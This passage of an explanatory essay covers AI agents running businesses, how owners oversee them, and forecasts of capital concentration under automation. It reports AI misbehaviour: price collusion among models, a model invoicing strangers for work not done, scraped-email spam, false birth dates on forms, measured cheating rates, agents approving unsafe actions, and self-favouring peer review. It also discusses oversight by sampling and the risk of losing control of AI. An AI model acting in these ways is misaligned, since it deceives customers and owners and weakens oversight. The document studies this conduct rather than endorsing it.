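Many of these experiments used older models, and better models lose less performance when information is split between agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two agents half of a puzzle. The weakest models lost about half of their usual success, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Agents recovered about 38 percent of the loss when instructed to ask questions, combine both halves and check the answer. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative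 Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in teams of two to five. The leading models passed 88 percent of tests that required them to get a fact from a teammate, compared with 30 percent for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The largest experiment found gains up to 1,024 agents. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. The last step used eight times as many agents to gain four percentage points, an inefficiency that an owner with plenty of money may accept. Larger groups also used more computing in total, so the result doesn't contradict the losses that Kim and colleagues found with a fixed budget.

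Zhan and colleagues gave the agents in that experiment no central coordinator, because they consider a coordinator's limited capacity the main obstacle to larger groups. The agents chose their own tasks, reviewed one another's work and developed specialised roles. This is nearly the opposite of Patel's firm, where one central mind directs everything. But all 1,024 agents worked towards a goal that someone else had set. So far, very large groups of agents look better suited to an owner who sets a goal and inspects the result than to one who wants to direct every decision.

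### Who controls the head office

The café model gives headquarters a single set of aims, but the executives, staff and board of a real headquarters, and the shareholders outside it, may want different things. When Walmart's headquarters took over decisions about what to stock, its central managers gained control from store managers. The chief executive gained control only to the extent that the central managers did what he wanted.

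AI could remove this dependence by replacing the central managers as well. The owner would then rely on the AI system for nearly all their information about the business. Patel sees this as the main weakness of his automated firm. The AI systems running it would "suddenly know everything", while shareholders would know as little as they do now, so the principal-agent problem would get worse. An owner with most of the votes could replace the system, but would first have to notice that something was wrong.

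Other AI agents could do some of the checking, though the evidence so far is mixed. Leading models almost always reported a teammate's misconduct in the small teams that Wu and colleagues tested. In larger teams, incomplete inspections left some misconduct unreported, and group pressure led agents to approve more unsafe actions.

An owner can also check a random sample of decisions. If 1 percent of a firm's decisions go against the owner's wishes, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This is true whether the firm makes a million decisions a year or a billion, so checking routine work doesn't have to take more of the owner's time as the firm grows. Sampling doesn't help with rare, large decisions, such as whether to replace the Model T. The owner has to judge those one at a time, and may not recognise a bad one even after reading everything the AI has written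 about it.

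## AI agents that run businesses: how much an owner can hand over

Since 2025, several companies have tested how well AI agents can run a whole business with real money. By the end of 2025, the best models could run an office vending machine at a profit. A shop and a café managed by AI were still losing money in September 2026. In a trial that began on November 30, three leading models started 15 businesses, all of which lost money. People did the physical work in most of these experiments and approved some decisions, so the agents took over only part of the owner's job.

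### A vending machine in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), versions of the company's Claude model ran a small shop for its employees. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, built the equipment and stocked the shelves. The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over Slack. The first phase lasted about a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

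The agent lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run such a business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a while told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although nearly all its customers worked there. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then began offering them again within days.

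For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts such required procedures among the most useful changes. The agent still had to check with a person before every purchase.

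Another change helped less. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they had many of the same weaknesses. An owner who wants agents to check one another may therefore need to use different models, or at least give the checker different instructions and information.

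Customers could also still trick the agents. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered to hire someone as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic had installed another machine, talked its agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Most shoppers would not try so hard, but a business that handled large sums would give people more reason to try.

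### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must handle daily fees, disruptions and suppliers who try to exploit it. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

Models have quickly become better at running businesses. In late 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in May 2025. Newer models have kept raising the record.

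Models compete against each other in another version of the simulation. In a contest among three models in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the version without competitors, though competition reduces what any one machine can make. The three models began coordinating their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. In a real market, an agent that arranged prices with rivals could expose its owner to a lawsuit, even if the owner didn't know about the deal.

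### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave AI agents two businesses that needed employees. It gave one agent, Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Visitors found far too many candles, empty front windows and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). By late April the shop had taken in about $2,000.

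Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Andon Labs, not Luna, is the staff's legal employer.

The second business was a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But in about its first month, the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and 120 eggs for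 a café without a stove, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. The staff put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. When an order dropped out of the window, the agent no longer had access to it. Better records should fix much of this problem, as they did in Project Vend.

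Both businesses were still losing money in September, though technews reports that Andon Labs saw them improve with each new model and expected them to become profitable. Both had to pay high rents and human wages, expenses that a machine in someone else's office doesn't have. Nobody ran a similar shop or café under a human manager for comparison, and many new ones lose money in their first months. The results show particular mistakes that a competent manager would avoid, but we can't tell from them how much worse the agents were overall than a human manager would have been.

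It is also unclear how many decisions the agents made alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an archived statement in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day on prices, orders and schedules, most made without human input. It also describes Luna taking broken tools and uncertain strategy questions to a human "Board". This is the agent's own account of its independence, and someone had asked for logs because such accounts are hard to check.

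### Starting a business from nothing

Agents have done worse when they had to find customers themselves. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had a computer, an email address, $350 and 24 hours to grow an existing phone app. It made some good changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447.

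Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models, each with $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The researchers immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Most agents were idle more than half the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

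Andon Labs set stricter rules for its newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses ran for 77 hours from November 30, 2026, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

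| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses came to $2,742, about 18 percent of the starting money, not counting computing costs. Most of Claude's revenue came from permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but Claude spent too much on advertising. The funeral business took in $338 from two orders but lost $503. Only 1.7 percent of people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for typical human-run businesses.

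The AI agent Astra finished first because it did so little. It had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra was nearly right over three days, since few human founders make a profit that quickly either, but a business run with the same caution for a year would fail. An owner therefore has to choose the period and the measure of success carefully, because an agent may pursue exactly the goal it is given.

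### Companies with almost no employees

Buying a business that already has customers avoids the hardest part of those trials. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has bought three small digital businesses and runs them with a network of agents called Steve. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue has risen 127.7 percent at one business and is 3 percent below its level at purchase at another, while the third is too new to judge. These are the company's own figures, and two businesses are too few to tell whether the agents or luck produced these results.

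Steve had some of the problems of a human organisation. During a website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. The system then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

Much larger companies have also operated with very few employees. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi, an American telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs, had sales of about $401 million in 2025 and a staff of two, its founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. Gallagher used AI to write code, make advertisements and answer customers. But other companies provided the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and help with legal compliance.

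Comparing Medvi's sales per employee (about $200 million) with Amazon's (less than $500,000) is misleading because Amazon employs its warehouse workers, while other firms employ the people who fill Medvi's prescriptions. Medvi's value added must also be far below its revenue, since it pays those suppliers. Having so few employees makes Gallagher less dependent on staff and more dependent on other firms. He can decide what to advertise and which suppliers to use, but he can't order a doctor to prescribe a drug, and losing a supplier could halt the business.

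### How much work agents can do alone

The evaluation group METR measures how much work can be delegated to an AI model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

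An agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time can still be useful if a computer can check its answers. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the agent needs two on average, and the owner can ignore the failures. Without such a check, the owner doesn't know which half of the results to use. Errors also build up when each step depends on the last, so a project with five steps at that success rate would succeed only about 3 percent of the time if nobody checked the work in between. METR's new, harder tasks have checkable answers, but nobody can look up whether selling funeral programmes is the right decision.

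In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Even if the estimate is accepted as it stands, people still led nearly three quarters of the work at a company with excellent access to AI and strong reasons to use it.

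Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to keep their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings.

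The models in Hong's tests also preferred their own output to better human work. This bias is a serious weakness in a system where agents review one another, and it is consistent with the failure of Project Vend's chief executive. An owner could leave such a system alone for months and receive only good reports, even if the work was poor.

### What still needs the owner

Two studies of programmers show where human time goes when AI does more of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. But even at the same failure rate, twice as many changes means twice as many failures to find and repair, and the reversal rate leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

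The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

These results are compatible because He and colleagues counted code changes, and a release also requires someone to decide which features customers want, check that the parts work together and judge whether the product is ready. If those jobs take as long as before, they limit how much faster products can be released. Some of the extra code may also have gone into products that few people wanted, which would explain why downloads lagged.

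So far, AI has mostly shifted human attention to choosing goals and checking results, though it has removed the need for attention on some narrower work, such as writing a program that has to pass a fixed set of tests. How far this loosens the attention limit depends on how long checking takes. If an owner working eight hours a day needed half an hour to check what agents produce in place of one person's eight-hour day, the owner could check the work of 16 people. If checking took one minute, the owner could check the work of 480. Amazon has 1.5 million employees, and to check that much work, the owner could spend only about a fiftieth of a second on each person's day.

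Owners of large companies already don't check everything, and random samples can cover much of the routine work. Large decisions are fewer and don't necessarily take longer in a bigger company. Deciding whether to enter a new country might take a week of an owner's time whether it involves ten million dollars or ten billion. An owner who gave up all routine management could therefore direct far more business than Ford did or Musk does without thinking any faster, provided the reports from below were accurate.

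### Agents that cheat

Reports are less likely to be accurate if agents cheat. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often models cheat in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

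Even low rates of cheating matter when an owner delegates thousands of tasks. If every task offered the same opportunity to cheat as these scenarios, Astra would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks, and Claude would almost certainly do so. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities, so the rates are better evidence of how the models rank than of how often a business would have trouble. The differences between models are so large that an owner's choice of model could matter more than any system of inspection.

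The three leading models behaved roughly in line with this ranking when they ran businesses for Andon Labs. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Claude refused to enter a false date, and Astra would not even accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business. But Neon was the most independent. It completed tasks that the other two sent to a human, while Astra asked for human help 21 times. An owner who wants to be left alone may be tempted to pick the less scrupulous agent for this reason. Honesty did not prevent sales, since Claude made 11 of the 12.

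### Unequal access to agents

Many people can get agents as good as these, so the agents don't automatically favour whoever is already rich. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways access can differ: availability (whether a person has an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents the person can run).

Anthropic tested how much an agent's quality matters in an experiment called Project Deal. It gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents got better deals, while telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice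 that they were doing worse.

The sums were tiny and the traders were colleagues, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other markets. But even a small advantage could matter to a business with thin margins. If a retailer spends 80 percent of its revenue on supplies and keeps 5 percent as profit, paying 2 percent less for them raises its profit by about a third. Some of that money would come from suppliers with weaker agents, who might never find out why their profits had fallen.

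The number of agents an owner can run depends more on wealth. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or roughly $5.60 an hour each, even though they were idle most of the time. At that price, a thousand agents would cost about $49 million a year. A large company could easily afford that, while most small businesses could afford only a few agents. However, each additional agent is less useful, as in the experiment where agents rebuilt a document converter.

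As long as developers sell their best models to everyone at the same price, businesses differ less in the quality of their AI agents than in the number they can afford to run. A café owner can use the same model as Walmart, but with fewer copies. A developer that kept its best model for itself would have an advantage that no customer could buy.

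## Trammell and Patel's forecast: whether owners of capital would end up with everything

AI agents could help an owner direct more capital, but the owner must first acquire it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel forecast that unless governments redistribute capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at the time of full automation, or to their heirs. They expect that machines will be able to run without workers, so nearly all income will go to owners, and that the most patient and best-placed owners will then grow richer faster than the others. Critics have challenged both parts of this argument.

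### Piketty's thesis and the past

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013). Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, because they can hire better money managers and buy investments closed to small savers.

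Unequal ownership of an asset creates unequal incomes only if the asset earns a lot. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and that this hardly affects inequality. Piketty's thesis therefore depends on what happens to the capital share, the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital, as the rich accumulate capital.

Trammell and Patel argue that capital's share of income has tended to fall as capital accumulates. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less, and workers earn more because there are too few of them to use all the hammers. Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert where a few people own every oasis and sell the water. Any one owner gains by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their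 combined income falls.

In these examples, capital is a gross complement to labour. It would be a gross substitute if extra machines stayed useful without extra workers. Economists distinguish the two by the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how strongly firms change their mix of capital and labour when relative prices change. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives the example of wages rising 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

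Suppose an economy earns 100, of which machine owners get 40 and workers 60. The number of workers stays the same while the number of machines grows. With *K* and *L* as the amounts of capital and labour relative to the start and *σ* as the elasticity, the standard formula for output is

*Y* = 100 × (0.4*K*^ρ + 0.6*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The owners' share is the first term in the brackets divided by the sum of both.

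| Machines | Owners' share (*σ* = 0.5) | Workers' income (*σ* = 0.5) | Owners' share (*σ* = 2) | Workers' income (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 40% | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| Twice as many | 25% | 94 | 49% | 70 |
| 100 times as many | 0.7% | 164 | 87% | 276 |

When the number of machines doubles, the owners' total income falls from 40 to 31 if machines and workers are complements, and rises to 66 if they are substitutes. Workers' income rises either way. With 100 times as many machines, workers earn more if machines are substitutes than if they are complements, even though their share of income has collapsed, because total output is so much larger. Workers' pay can therefore rise while their share of output falls.

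Piketty thought capital and labour had long been gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel side with his critics, who think they have been complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence of this in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarcer than before but its share of income fell slightly instead of rising. But governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that excluding housing and properly counting depreciation reverses the pattern.

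### Whether workers' share would fall to zero

Full automation would let capital substitute for labor, which it now complements. If machines could build, run and repair other machines, adding more of them would stay useful even without more workers, and Trammell and Patel expect that capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but production would be possible without them.

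Albrecht finds it plausible that the capital share will rise but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in every task, capital would have to keep growing forever for that to happen. In the table, even a hundredfold increase in capital leaves workers with 13 percent of income. Owners will keep adding machines only as long as the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete, and savers might want another 3 percent. Machines would then have to earn 33 percent a year, however many there already were. If a shortage of land or energy pushed the return below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with the capital share at 70 or 80 percent.

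The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. If chips lose 30 percent of their value because equally good new ones cost 30 percent less, their owner can also replace them for 30 percent less. Shortages are a better reason to expect a limit, but that limit may be far off, since Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income.

A capital share of 70 percent would also be enough to change who gets the income. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households hold. If all capital income were divided the same way, this 1 percent would receive 38 percent of national income from capital alone.

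Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion but separate AI software from the machines it runs. In their model, physical capital such as chips and robots needs instructions from either people or AI. As long as some essential tasks require people, workers keep a stable share of income, because the remaining human work becomes scarce and well paid. Once AI can do every essential task, the income shares of human work and AI software fall toward zero, and physical capital's share rises toward 100 percent. Software's share might rise sharply for a while first, so owners of AI models would need to buy hardware during that period to stay rich.

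### Whether people would keep paying for people

In Patel's June 2026 *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas argued that workers' share doesn't have to collapse even if machines can make everything, because some services are worth more when a person provides them. A doctor's paperwork could be automated, for example, while patients still paid to hear a diagnosis from a human. If people quickly got enough of what machines make, its price would fall faster than its quantity rose, and people would devote a larger share of their spending to human services.

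Imas tested this preference with an art print that people could buy with real money. When only one copy existed, they offered much more for a print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers valued a connection with the artist and that mass production weakened it.

Workers have found new kinds of work before. The technology writer Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent did two centuries later. A product can also become far more plentiful without taking a growing share of spending. Patel mentioned research by Jones which found that computing's share of the economy had fallen even though the number of transistors had grown perhaps a trillionfold. That may be changing,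 since renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier because better AI models had made the chip more useful.

Trammell replied by imagining a Mongolian economist several centuries ago who was asked what people would buy once machines did most of the work. The economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things for machines to make, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way.

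He also argued that the average person's tastes may not matter for long. People who never get enough of what machines can produce, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, have more reason to save than people who are content. These savers will end up with most of the wealth, and almost all of their spending will go to machines. Imas answered that if most people are content, returns on capital will be low, so the rich will have less reason to invest and will spend more.

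As Imas acknowledged, nobody has the data to settle this. An experiment with art prints can't show what people would buy if they were a hundred times richer. But services performed by people could slow the concentration of ownership even if they made up a small part of the economy. A barista who earns high wages from rich customers can save part of those wages and buy shares, while someone with neither wages nor capital can't start saving.

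### How unequal ownership already is

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75.

Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to rise because the rich own more of the assets that automation would make productive. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The richest tenth of households own 93 percent of the stock held by households, and the poorer half own 1 percent, so the Gini coefficient for stock ownership is well over 0.9. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has more than doubled since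 2000.

Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at "say, 0.95", even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The number is an illustration and doesn't come from a model. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would be 0.95 if 5 percent of people, or about 17 million in the United States, shared all income equally and everyone else had none.

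Inequality between countries might also stop shrinking. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, a country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

### How patient owners could pull away

Trammell and Patel then drop the assumption that all owners behave alike. Of two owners with equal fortunes, one might save 90 percent of the income from their fortune and the other 60 percent. At an interest rate of 30 percent, which is possible if machines quickly reproduce themselves, the first fortune grows by 27 percent a year and the second by 18 percent. At 5 percent interest, they grow by 4.5 and 3 percent.

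| Years | Patient owner's share of the total at 5% interest | At 30% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 68% |
| 30 | 61% | 90% |
| 50 | 67% | 98% |

After thirty years at 30 percent interest, the less patient owner's fortune is 143 times its original size but makes up only a tenth of the total.

The speed of this divergence depends on how people spend. At 30 percent interest, the less patient owner spends 12 percent of their fortune each year, compared with 2 percent when interest is 5 percent. If the less patient owner instead kept spending 2 percent and the patient one 0.5 percent, the patient one would have only 64 percent of the total after fifty years, even at 30 percent interest. High returns therefore speed up concentration only if impatient owners respond by spending a much larger share of their wealth.

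Differences in returns could have the same effect as differences in saving. Much economic growth comes from small private firms that expand quickly, and most people can't invest in them. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to replace talented investors, so that people who spend the same amount on advice get equally good advice. But richer people can buy more advice and may have access to better investments.

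Automation could also stop entrepreneurs from making new fortunes, which have limited the share of wealth held by people who were already rich. Today a founder with a good idea keeps part of the company even if investors supply all the money. If AI systems started the companies, the founder's share would go to the systems' owners.

A family could still lose its fortune through events such as a spendthrift heir's overspending, but it would almost never recover, because nobody could rebuild a fortune through work. Foundations would be less exposed to such losses. American law requires most of them to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

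Owners also differ in how much risk they take. Investors who follow the *Kelly rule* choose the bets that give their wealth the highest long-run growth rate (the highest expected logarithm of wealth). Suppose a bet has a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, but also a 99.4 percent chance of going broke within ten bets. Under the Kelly rule, an investor stakes 20 percent of their wealth each time, which gives typical growth of 2 percent per bet. Staking 5 percent gives 0.9 percent, and staking 40 percent makes wealth shrink slightly.

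If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. This could take a very long time. In the example, the Kelly investor would need about 190 bets to become nine times as rich as an investor who started with the same wealth but staked 5 percent.

Newer models neither confirm nor refute this further spiral. Growiec and colleagues assume that inequality within each type of capital stays constant, so income in their model becomes only as unequal as capital already is. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) let returns differ among 2,000 simulated households while machines took over up to about 95 percent of tasks. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63, below today's American figure. The richest 1 percent's share depended heavily on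 how much returns varied between households.

| Spread of returns (standard deviation) | Share of the richest 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 39% |

Wealth never ended up with a few households in the simulation because wage earners kept buying shares and newcomers with little wealth kept replacing households that died. Capital and labour were also complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove or weaken all of these conditions, so the simulation doesn't test their forecast. The simulation does suggest that extreme concentration requires more than a high degree of automation.

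### Whether the owners would keep their property

Thompson, writing in Stratechery, doubts that today's rules of ownership would last. He thinks it would be odd for AI to become so capable yet remain under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. He considers it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If they kept control, he expects ideas about property would change considerably.

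Trammell and Patel's forecast applies only if governments don't redistribute capital. They think democracies would find redistribution easier in some ways, because they would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder in others, because capital could move abroad more easily. How long the law would have to protect owners depends on the interest rate. In the example of the two fortunes, the patient owner needs about 150 years to reach 90 percent of the total at 5 percent interest, but only thirty years at 30 percent. Property law has often stayed stable for thirty years, though changes as large as full automation have been rare.

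If AI systems stopped obeying people, the systems' legal owners could lose out too. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy where AI systems keep the income they earn and buy machines. Even if these systems respected human property, people's share of the economy would gradually vanish. Inequality among people might then fall again, because AI systems would own the fastest-growing wealth.

Thompson also asks whether ownership would matter if machines met everyone's material needs. It might matter little for consumption, but people who didn't own the machines would still have no say in what the machines built next.

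### What has happened to workers' share so far

American workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

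AI can't explain most of the decline. A chart accompanying Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the nonfarm business figure at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the 13-point fall happened more than a decade before companies began using generative AI. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad among the causes, with automation and potentially AI as more recent ones.

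Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the productivity gains behind the latest figures largely predate the AI boom. He credits older kinds of automation, slower hiring and capital spending, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. But he thinks workers' share could keep falling, even below 50 percent, if the gains stay concentrated in a few firms. Imas questions how much of the long decline is real. He told Patel that statisticians had changed their methods over the decades, and cited research that found no fall when the accounting is kept constant.

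Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate how far AI could lower workers' share of income by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published their model. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and workers' share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 percent higher. In the mildest scenario, AI raises GDP by only 1.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and leave out rapid advances in robotics.

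In this model, the economy's tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Workers' share of income still falls, because AI moves tasks from people to machines and owners can't add capital quickly enough to bring its return back down. So a falling labour share, even one caused by AI, wouldn't show that the economy had entered the state Trammell and Patel describe. Better evidence would be a capital share that kept rising after years of heavy investment, when returns should normally have fallen.

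### A wealthy class or a handful of people

Even if every step of the forecast held, there could be many owners. The richest 1 percent of American households number about 1.3 million. If they all saved and invested the same way, they might together end up with nearly everything, but none of them would gain on the others, as in Christiano's model.

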